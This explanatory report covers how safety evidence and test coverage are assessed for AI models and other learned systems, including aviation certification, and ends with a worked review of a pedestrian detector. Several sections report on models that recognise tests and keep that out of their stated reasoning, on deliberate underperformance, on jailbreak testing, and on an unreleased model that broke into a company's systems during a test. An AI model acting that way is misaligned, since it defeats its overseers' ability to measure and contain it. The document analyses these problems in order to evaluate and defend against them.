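Without an operational design domain (ODD), developers often measure coverage against a list of harms, such as fraud, weapons and self-harm. SorryBench, a public test set, has over 400 harmful prompts in 44 categories. A developer who runs them all can report 100% coverage of the categories, but each category has only about ten prompts. If a model passes ten independent tests in a category, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate there is still 26%. The list also leaves out variations in how people ask. Covering each category in 20 languages and 30 styles of request would mean testing 26,400 combinations.

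Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RACC*, propose measuring coverage inside the model instead. Neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that tests activate, treats a recipe and a request for a weapon as equally useful tests. RACC tries to count only activity related to harmful requests:

1. Run 100 harmful prompts through the model and record the activity in its middle layers.
2. Use principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the 64 directions in which this activity varies most. Wei and colleagues treat these as safety concepts.
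3. For each new prompt, calculate how far its activity lies along each direction.
4. Count what the whole test set reaches.

The calculation in step 3 is

activation of concept *j* = *v*ⱼ · (*h* − *m*),

where *h* is the prompt's activity, *m* is the average over the 100 prompts and *v*ⱼ is the direction. In the simplest of RACC's six criteria, a concept counts as covered if at least one prompt pushes its activation above a threshold. If a test set does this for 34 of the 64 concepts, coverage is 53%. Two other criteria count concepts that are among a prompt's strongest, and ranges of activation. The remaining three count pairs of concepts that occur together, clusters of similar prompts, and unusual prompts far from the centre of a cluster.

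The team tried RACC on three open models, versions of Vicuna, Llama 2 and Qwen 2.5 with about 7 billion parameters each. They began with a plain set of harmful prompts and added different kinds of prompt to it. A useful measure should rise for new harmful prompts, rise further for "jailbreaks" (prompts that succeed in getting a harmful answer), and hardly move for rewordings or harmless questions. These are the average changes on SorryBench:

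| Prompts added | RACC, average of six criteria | Average of five neuron measures |
|---|---|---|
| More harmful prompts | +5.8% | +8.7% |
| Rewordings of the existing prompts | +1.7% | +7.8% |
| Harmless prompts | +0.8% | +21.6% |
| Successful jailbreaks | +7.7% | +9.6% |

The neuron measures rose most for harmless prompts, which makes them nearly useless for this purpose. RACC ranked the four additions correctly. On a second test set, ORBench, harmless prompts raised the neuron average by 43%. RACC also rose when 100 prompts covered ten types of harm instead of two, so it can help a developer remove repetitive tests and notice missing ones.

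The evidence that RACC favours jailbreaks is weaker. On Vicuna, adding jailbreaks and adding ordinary harmful prompts each raised the six-criterion average by 7.6%. The scores are also hard to compare between models. With the same threshold, the plain SorryBench prompts covered 53% of Vicuna's concepts, 49% of Llama's and 99% of Qwen's. Qwen's score on that criterion could hardly rise further, but that does not mean its testing was complete.

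RACC also depends on a list that may be incomplete. If the 100 starting prompts include nothing about a certain hazard, the 64 directions may not represent it, and coverage could reach 100% without any test of that hazard. Like neuron coverage, RACC requires access to the model's weights and does not evaluate its answers, so a model that complied with every harmful request could score as well as one that refused them all.

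### Models that recognise tests

Unlike a camera, a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested, such as an implausibly neat scenario, and respond differently. In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts and asked which came from evaluations. On the ranking measure used for the sepsis models, where guessing gives 0.5, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. Newer models are much more capable, so these figures are probably out of date.

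Anthropic counts cases in which a model writes that it may be in a test, but this can miss cases where the model recognizes a test without saying so. The count improved from the previous version to Claude Opus 4.6. However, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's report that further analysis suggested the model could often tell tests from real use without mentioning it. Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards, agreed with Anthropic that this was not yet distorting the results much.

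Measures of whether a model suspects it is being tested can also disagree. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that this later model voiced such suspicion more often than its recent predecessors, while Anthropic's automated audit indicated the opposite. Anthropic believed the audit was wrong on this point. It also relied on trials by its own staff and on test environments that it thought the model could not distinguish from real ones. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 has an unusual ability to control what appears in its written reasoning, which makes a lack of stated suspicion even less informative.

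The possible effect on a failure rate is easy to calculate. Suppose a model recognises a share *a* of the tests and never fails in those. If it behaves in the other tests as it does in real use, then

failure rate in use = measured failure rate ÷ (1 − *a*).

If the model recognised 80% of tests, a measured failure rate of 0.2% would mean a rate of 1% in use. Only 600 of 3,000 passed tests would be informative, and the 95% upper bound would rise from 0.1% to 0.5%. Running more tests of the same kind does not help an assessor who has no estimate of *a*.

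Tests built from real work should reduce the problem. OpenAI replays records from Codex, its programming assistant, to see how a new model behaves, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. Such records contain fewer artificial clues, but they cover only tasks people have already given an agent.

### Tests that underestimate a model

A failed capability test shows only that a model did not complete a task under the test's conditions. The testers may have written poor instructions, withheld a useful tool or stopped too soon. If a model has a 5% chance of completing a dangerous task on each attempt, a single attempt will usually fail, but 50 independent attempts have a 92% chance of at least one success. Refusals can also hide ability, so Anthropic also tests versions without safeguards. A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call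 sandbagging. Anthropic found no instances of this in its monitoring of Mythos 5.1.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists "full capability elicitation" among developers' common commitments in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. This means that developers' tests should not underestimate what a model can do. The commitment is hard to verify, because someone may always find better tools or instructions later. Capability results are therefore good evidence that a model can do something, but weaker evidence that it can't.

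During a test in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do, according to its chief scientist (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI then made monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires about 20% more computation. A developer can use the same reasoning in a safety argument. If tests may understate a model's ability, the safeguards should be strong enough for a more capable model than the tests indicate.

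### How much access an auditor needs

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send queries to a model will miss too much. With the weights, auditors can calculate which changes to an input push the model towards a failure, examine its internal activity, and retrain a copy to see what abilities its refusals conceal. All three methods are directly relevant to whether a model recognises tests and whether tests underestimate its abilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents, data and the developer's own test results, because queries can't reveal how the developer chose which results to publish.

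Developers have a serious reason to guard the weights, because each additional person with access is another route for theft and nobody can recall a stolen copy. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors need to run tests on the weights but don't need to take a copy. Auditors could work on the developer's premises, or through an interface that runs the calculations without revealing the weights, under contracts that penalise leaks. This answers much of the objection, although a secure site costs money and the developer still controls access.

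Developers have moved towards outside assessment. Anthropic still runs most of its evaluations itself, with outside testers for some risks. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, announced a pilot with the outside organisations Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work on site in a secure environment and assess the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An assessor who reads the reports should check what each organisation could examine and whether OpenAI could delay or remove a finding.

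Independent assessment is still largely voluntary for the companies. OpenAI has backed California bills on independent safety assessments and standards for AI auditors. Outsiders can compare what companies disclose. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broad tests and varied work with outside testers. It gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing overall grades. These grades concern the companies' practices and do not estimate how often any model fails.

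### What the EU code requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet the AI Act. Under its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, developers who sign agree to assess risks such as help with weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control. They must test the model with suitable methods, such as question sets, red-teaming and studies of how much it helps people, and must try to draw out its full ability. They must also use evidence from beyond the model, such as incident data, and keep collecting evidence after release.

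The developer sets this out in a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. The report must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning would fail. Outside evaluators must normally take part, except in cases such as a model similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code does not prescribe a failure rate or a percentage of coverage.

Developers define their own levels of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company intends to comply with the European rules and a Californian law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the framework counts a risk as systemic if a single incident could foreseeably kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. This definition sets a threshold for severity, but a failure budget would also need a limit on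 how often such incidents may occur.

The code also calls for evidence about the organisation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a company must assign four duties: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. An assessor can check these assignments far more easily than a claim that a model's abilities fall below a threshold.

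### OpenAI's safety cases

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. OpenAI wants these documents to become full safety cases, which it calls an "aspirational north star". It doubts that such cases can yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour appears at each level of capability. Several senior managers would review each case, and any of them could veto the run, according to *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网.

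OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, applies the idea to a model's whole development. A model and its safeguards have to pass a safety review before the model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. If the evidence is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

OpenAI uses different evidence at each stage. During research, it does not think it can rely on the model to behave well, so it relies mainly on isolating and monitoring the model. It tests the isolation by having its strongest models try to break it. Before staff use the model in their ordinary work, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow what it does. Before public release, OpenAI adds more safety tests, automated attacks and, for the most capable models, outside testing.

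Isolation is the easiest of these safeguards to specify, since a network connection is either open or closed. Once the public can use the model, the safety argument depends much more on the model's behavior and on classifiers that screen requests, and the test evidence for both is weaker. OpenAI's own safety advisers and a committee of its foundation's board oversee these decisions, so the review is not certification by an outside authority.

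## Building the safety case and deciding what coverage is worth

An assessor may have test results, proofs, data records and monitor logs and still not know whether together they support the developer's claim. In a safety case, the developer writes down the reasoning that connects this evidence to the claim. Some standards require particular evidence for a safety case and others leave the choice to the developer, as Graydon and Holloway explain in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, a NASA paper on whether software safety standards work.

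### From evidence to argument

The developer divides the main claim into sub-claims, gives evidence for each, and states the assumptions on which the argument depends. Reviewers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail. Part of a safety case for the braking camera, with invented figures, might look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | The car fails to brake for a stopped vehicle at most once in ten million hours |
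| First sub-claim | The camera's network misses a stopped vehicle at most once in 10,000 hours |
| Evidence | 30,000 hours of representative driving without a miss |
| Second sub-claim | A separate monitor overlooks at most one in 1,000 of the network's misses |
| Evidence | 3,000 deliberately caused misses, all caught |
| Assumptions | The brakes always work, and whatever blinds the network does not also blind the monitor |
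| Defeater | Low sun dazzles both the network's camera and the monitor's |

Each test supports its sub-claim with 95% confidence, so it has a 5% chance of passing a component that is just over its limit. The chance that at least one test wrongly passes a component could therefore be almost 10%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer has to halve each test's chance of a wrong pass to 2.5%, which takes about 37,000 hours of driving and 3,700 caught misses.

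Some defeaters show that a claim is false, as a crash would. Others undermine the evidence, for example by showing that the labels were wrong. A third kind shows that sound evidence does not establish the claim, as when all 30,000 hours of driving took place in summer. The developer can answer the low-sun defeater by testing in low sun, giving the monitor a radar, or excluding low sun from the operational design domain (ODD). If nobody can answer a defeater, it should stay in the safety case, where the assessor will see it.

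Software can do some of this checking. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) translates a safety case for a drone into logical rules, so that a program can check for contradictory claims and missing elements. Such a program could detect that one sub-claim includes night driving and another does not, but it would miss low sun if nobody had put it on the list.

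### The Overarching Properties

In 2016, the FAA began looking for a minimum set of properties that would be enough to certify a product, according to *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021). The result was three "Overarching Properties":

- **Intent:** the written description of what the product should do is correct and complete, compared with what people want from it.
- **Correctness:** the product does what the description says, under foreseeable operating conditions.
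- **Innocuity:** any part of the product that the description does not require has no unacceptable effect.

*Understanding the Overarching Properties* (Holloway, 2019) explains the properties' purpose and history but is not official guidance. According to the white paper, the properties are too abstract to be a complete means of compliance, and engineers are expected to refine them for machine learning. Paul and colleagues attempt this in their July 2026 study for the FAA, using the hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway after landing. They apply the properties only to the neural networks and leave the rest of the aircraft to existing standards.

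To show intent, the developer needs requirements that are correct and complete, and training data that suit the operating conditions. The study's own examples show how hard this is. Its requirements include computing the angle between the aircraft and the runway but omit the aircraft's distance from the centreline, which the flight computer also needs. A network that never estimated the distance could pass every test written from those requirements.

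The data have a similar gap. The proposed system has cameras on the nose and both wings, but all the images came from a simulated camera on the right wing of one type of aircraft, on one runway. Paul and colleagues chose this public data set to develop their argument rather than to certify a product. In a real application, the nose and left-wing cameras would need data of their own.

To check correctness, a separate team tests both the trained network and the version installed on the aircraft's hardware, using data that the developers have not used. The argument depends on every image being cropped, converted to greyscale and shrunk to 8 by 16 pixels in the same way during training, testing and flight. Engineers have to verify this preparation separately, because a different way of shrinking the image could invalidate the test results.

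Innocuity is the hardest property to show, because nobody can tell which parts of a neural network are unnecessary. Paul and colleagues therefore ask the developer to identify every way the network could contribute to an unacceptable outcome, and to write a requirement that deals with each one. If the list is complete and the requirements work, no part of the network can cause such an outcome. Paul and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that proving the list complete is hard.

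Some of those requirements apply to other equipment. A network cannot detect all its own errors, so the design relies on the flight computer to raise an alert when the three networks keep disagreeing. For the innocuity argument, it is enough that this requirement exists, on the assumption that someone else will verify that the computer meets it.

Even a computer that meets this requirement may not keep the aircraft safe. In one version of the design, no human supervises the landing. An alert would signal that the steering data are unreliable but would not supply better data, and losing the steering is itself a catastrophic failure. The designers would need another source of guidance or a safe way to stop.

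Paul and colleagues leave several questions open, including how to calculate a network's failure probability and how to test efficiently whether a data set represents complex operating conditions. An assessor could therefore use their argument to find missing evidence, but not yet to approve a system whose failure could be catastrophic.

### The dispute over certification credit

In their paper on the VerticalCAS collision-avoidance system, Stefani and colleagues make the most detailed case for letting a domain coverage figure satisfy part of an authority's safety requirement. With their procedure, a developer can see what is still untested, and an auditor with the same bins and test records can repeat the count. They read EASA's guidance as requiring complete coverage and would accept nothing less than a test in every admissible combination, although EASA sets no percentage.

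A second argument for coverage rests on aviation's safety record. Levy and Perl write in *Bounding the Black Box* that no recorded commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software developed and certified under DO-178, the aircraft-software standard that includes structural coverage. They use this record to argue for measurable safety limits in general, and the record supports coverage in particular only if coverage helped produce it.

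Critics point out that testing a condition can still miss a failure in it. Stefani and colleagues accept this, citing a model of software faults by Voas. To reveal a fault, a test must run the faulty part, the fault must disturb the program's internal state, and the disturbance must reach the output. Testing a combination of conditions meets only the first requirement. If a camera confuses pedestrians in dark coats with shadows, a test in "night, rain, 40 km/h" with a pedestrian in white will not reveal the fault.

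The applicant also chooses the denominator of the percentage. *Silent Success* (2026), a paper on software checks that passed without justification, surveys existing tools and finds none that establishes whether the cases it receives match the domain of the claim. The paper also describes nine failures in which people treated evidence for a weak claim as support for a stronger one. In seven, a single query, command or comparison would have caught the mistake.

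A third objection is to using coverage as a target. *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) recommends using coverage to find poorly tested code but not as a target for quality. If an authority demands 98% coverage, a developer can reach it by choosing the easiest test in each combination.

The middle position is that adequate coverage is necessary for approval but not sufficient. Stefani and colleagues themselves call coverage "a structural prerequisite for, rather than a guarantee of, correct behavior". This position withstands all three objections better than the alternatives, because an untested condition leaves a gap in the evidence even if testing it would prove little.

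A fixed requirement of 100% coverage would still be a mistake for many systems, because it ignores how often each combination occurs. Stefani and colleagues contrast their approach with one by Cotroneo and colleagues, who choose tests according to expected use. An authority could instead require the developer to test each gap, exclude it from the ODD, or explain why it does not matter. Aircraft engineers already do something similar when their tests leave some code unexecuted.

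### What studies of ordinary software found

Researchers have tested the link between coverage and fault detection much more thoroughly in ordinary software than in learned models. Inozemtseva and Holmes studied five Java programs with about 80,000 to 724,000 lines of code. They drew 31,000 random sets of 3 to 3,000 tests from the developers' own tests. They then made thousands of copies of each program, called mutants, each with one small mistake such as a reversed condition, and measured how well each set found faults by counting the mutants it caught.

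They measured correlation on a scale where 1 means that a set with higher coverage always catches more, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means that it always catches less. These are the results before they allowed for the number of tests:

| Program | Correlation with share of all mutants caught | Correlation with share caught in the code the tests ran | Modified condition coverage of the full test set |
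|---|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 to 0.77 | 49% |
| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 to 0.84 | 67% |
| HSQLDB | 0.79 to 0.81 | −0.35 | 9% |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.53 | 27% |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 | 70% |

Larger test sets cover more code and catch more mutants. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only sets of the same size, the correlations between coverage and fault detection fell. For Joda Time they dropped to about zero, while for Apache POI the correlation with all mutants caught stayed between 0.46 and 0.85. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than simple ones. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that aviation's requirement for modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the strictest kind in its software standard, may raise costs without necessarily improving quality.

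That conclusion goes further than their data. No random set could have higher coverage than the full set it came from, so none exceeded 70% on the measure closest to MC/DC. Aviation requires 100% MC/DC at the highest assurance level. Several earlier studies found that fault detection improves mainly at high coverage, and *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* (2026) reports a similar result from Chekam and colleagues. Inozemtseva and Holmes acknowledge that they could have missed this effect.

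In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, Chen, Gopinath, Holmes and colleagues (2020) later also argued that comparing equal-sized test sets does not reflect how people write tests. A developer who wants to cover more code writes more tests, and those tests find more faults. Holding the number of tests fixed therefore removes part of the benefit of seeking coverage.

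Chen and colleagues instead built test sets by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size on 231 real faults from Java programs. On average, the sets chosen for coverage were more likely to detect the fault. But when they took a set that detected a fault and kept only enough tests to preserve its coverage, the smaller set often missed the fault. This supports using coverage to choose the next test, but also suggests that testing shouldn't stop as soon as coverage reaches its target.

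Results from software in use are less encouraging. *On the Effectiveness of Snapshot Testing* reports that Kochhar and colleagues examined 100 open-source Java projects and found no significant relationship between coverage and the number of bugs users reported after release. This does not show that coverage is useless, because popular projects may attract both more tests and more bug reports. Kochhar and colleagues also studied two large systems and found that coverage correlated moderately with test effectiveness in one and strongly in the other.

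In the most recent of these studies, *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 language models write over 100,000 tests for 318 pieces of Java code, each in a faulty and a corrected version. When the models wrote tests from correct code, coverage helped to predict which models' tests would catch a bug introduced later, but it was unreliable when the code might already contain the bug. A test written from faulty code may simply record the faulty behaviour as the right answer.

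An assessor of a learned model usually needs to find out whether the model already has dangerous faults, so the correct test answers have to come from somewhere else. If a carmaker uses a pedestrian detector to label the images it will be tested on, the detector can miss the same people in every combination of conditions and still score 100%.

These experiments give reason to doubt that high coverage means effective tests, but none of them measured coverage of operating conditions. An authority that wanted to give that kind of coverage more credit would need similar experiments on learned models.

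### What aviation's record shows

Aircraft software has an excellent safety record, but Graydon and Holloway question whether its standards are the reason. Careful developers may both follow the standard and build safe software, in which case their care could explain the record. Some participants at the workshop behind their paper thought the best teams would build acceptably safe software without a standard. Assessors also differ in how strictly they apply the rules, and a standard that worked for older systems may work less well for more complex or autonomous ones.

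The effect of coverage is even harder to isolate, because DO-178C, the current edition, requires many other practices too. Comparing Level A software with Level B software, which does not need MC/DC, would not isolate it either, because the two levels apply to different functions and failures are too rare to reveal a small difference.

The record also depends on what counts as a software failure. MCAS, a program on Boeing's 737 MAX, relied on one sensor at a time and pushed the aircraft's nose down when that sensor indicated that the nose was too high. False readings set it off repeatedly on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. The program met its requirements, but those requirements allowed one faulty sensor to trigger it repeatedly, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and counter the movement.

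Tests written from those requirements could have exercised every condition in the code and passed. MCAS is therefore consistent with Levy and Perl's statement about software failures, but it also shows that certified software can be unsafe. In terms of the Overarching Properties, it had correctness but lacked intent. Similarly, a developer could test a braking camera's learned model in every listed condition and still miss the danger of a false alarm if the requirements assumed that drivers would always notice one in time.

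### When full coverage is enough

Full coverage can establish that a model has no errors if the set of possible inputs is finite, the specification gives the correct answer for each input, and someone checks all of the model's answers. Each input is then its own cell, so a cell that passes contains no untested inputs that could fail. The applicant also cannot reduce the number of inputs to test, because the system's interface determines which inputs are possible.

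A controller with five inputs of 20 settings each has 3.2 million input combinations, which a computer could check in under an hour at 1,000 a second. If the controller's output also depends on its previous output, that counts as a sixth input. The check has to use the version installed in the product, and that version must always give the same output for the same input. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* applied this kind of exhaustive check to collision-avoidance tables, where it guaranteed agreement with the table but not that the table's advice was safe.

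Cameras are far outside this special case. Even the runway network's tiny images have 128 pixels with 256 brightness levels each, which makes 256¹²⁸, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible images. For such a model, "100% coverage" always refers to groups of inputs, not individual inputs.

### Assessing a pedestrian detector

A hypothetical carmaker applies for approval of an emergency braking system that uses a learned pedestrian detector. The driver remains responsible, and the system brakes if the driver does not react to a pedestrian ahead. The carmaker reports 98% domain coverage and says the detector found 99.9% of pedestrians in 5,880 tests.

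The authority has set a limit of one missed pedestrian in ten million hours. According to accident and near-miss records, a car needs this kind of braking about once in 10,000 hours, so the detector may miss at most one pedestrian in 1,000 such encounters. If the records are wrong and the need arises once in 2,000 hours, the limit becomes one in 5,000. The assessor should check how often the need arises before looking at the coverage.

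The assessor then asks for the full list of conditions, including any that the carmaker removed. The list covers five speed ranges, four kinds of lighting, four kinds of weather, five types of pedestrian and three degrees of concealment behind other objects, for a total of 1,200 combinations. The carmaker ran five tests in each of 1,176 of these. The original list also included snow, which the carmaker removed before testing. The test records show six missed pedestrians, all on unlit roads at night. The 24 untested combinations are also on unlit roads.

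| Question | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| What is the coverage if snow counts? | 1,176 ÷ 1,500 | 78% |
| How high could the miss rate be, if the tests resembled real use? | 95% upper bound for 6 misses in 5,880 tests | 1 in 500, twice the limit |
| How often did the detector miss people on unlit roads? | 6 ÷ 1,380 | 1 in 230 |
| What do the untested combinations allow, if they make up 3% of encounters? | 3% ÷ 0.1% | 30 times the limit |

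The carmaker might respond by removing unlit roads from the ODD. That would leave 900 combinations, all tested, and 4,500 tests without a miss. Coverage would rise from 98% to 100% although the detector had not changed. The upper bound would appear to be about one miss in 1,500, well within the limit.

The assessor should not accept that bound. The carmaker chose the new ODD after seeing where the detector failed, and it spread the tests evenly over the combinations instead of matching real use. It also simulated four of the five tests in each combination. The remaining 900 real tests could support a bound of only about one in 300, even if they were a fair sample.

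The definition of a pass matters too. If "found" means that the detector marked the pedestrian in at least one image, some detections may have come too late. At 50 km/h, a car that takes 0.3 seconds to respond and then brakes hard needs about 16 metres to stop. If the detector first marked the pedestrian within that distance in 45 of the 4,500 tests, the real failure rate in those tests was 1%, ten times the limit.

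The assessor should refuse the application as submitted, but could approve a narrower one on these conditions:

1. **A fresh test.** An independent team stages 3,000 encounters on lit roads and in daylight, in proportion to real use, and the car brakes in time in all of them. The carmaker can choose 4,740 encounters with one permitted failure instead, but has to decide beforehand.
2. **A limit on false braking.** Coverage of encounters with pedestrians says nothing about braking for nobody. If the authority allows one false stop in 100,000 hours, the carmaker needs 300,000 hours of ordinary driving without one. The system can run silently in 1,000 cars for 300 days, at an hour a day each.
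3. **A check on the conditions.** The car must recognise snow and unlit roads, and tell the driver that the approved performance does not apply there.
4. **Reports and retesting.** The carmaker reports every missed pedestrian and false stop, and repeats the relevant tests before it installs a new version of the detector.

The third condition leaves the authority to choose between switching the system off on unlit roads and allowing it there under a separate claim, such as at most one miss in 100. Switching it off would be the simplest way to enforce the ODD, but the detector found the pedestrian in 1,374 of the 1,380 tests on unlit roads. A driver who has not seen someone in the dark may be better off with a system that usually works. The existing results suggest the system could meet the one-in-100 limit, but the carmaker would still have to test the 24 missing combinations and run a new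 test with conditions in realistic proportions.

The assessor should refuse even the narrower application if the detector fails the fresh test and the carmaker wants to repeat the test with the same detector until it passes. The assessor should also refuse if the car cannot tell lit roads from unlit ones, because it could not then enforce the approved conditions. Another reason to refuse is that the carmaker will not hand over the list of combinations and the reasons for each removal, since nobody outside the company could then check what the 98% refers to.
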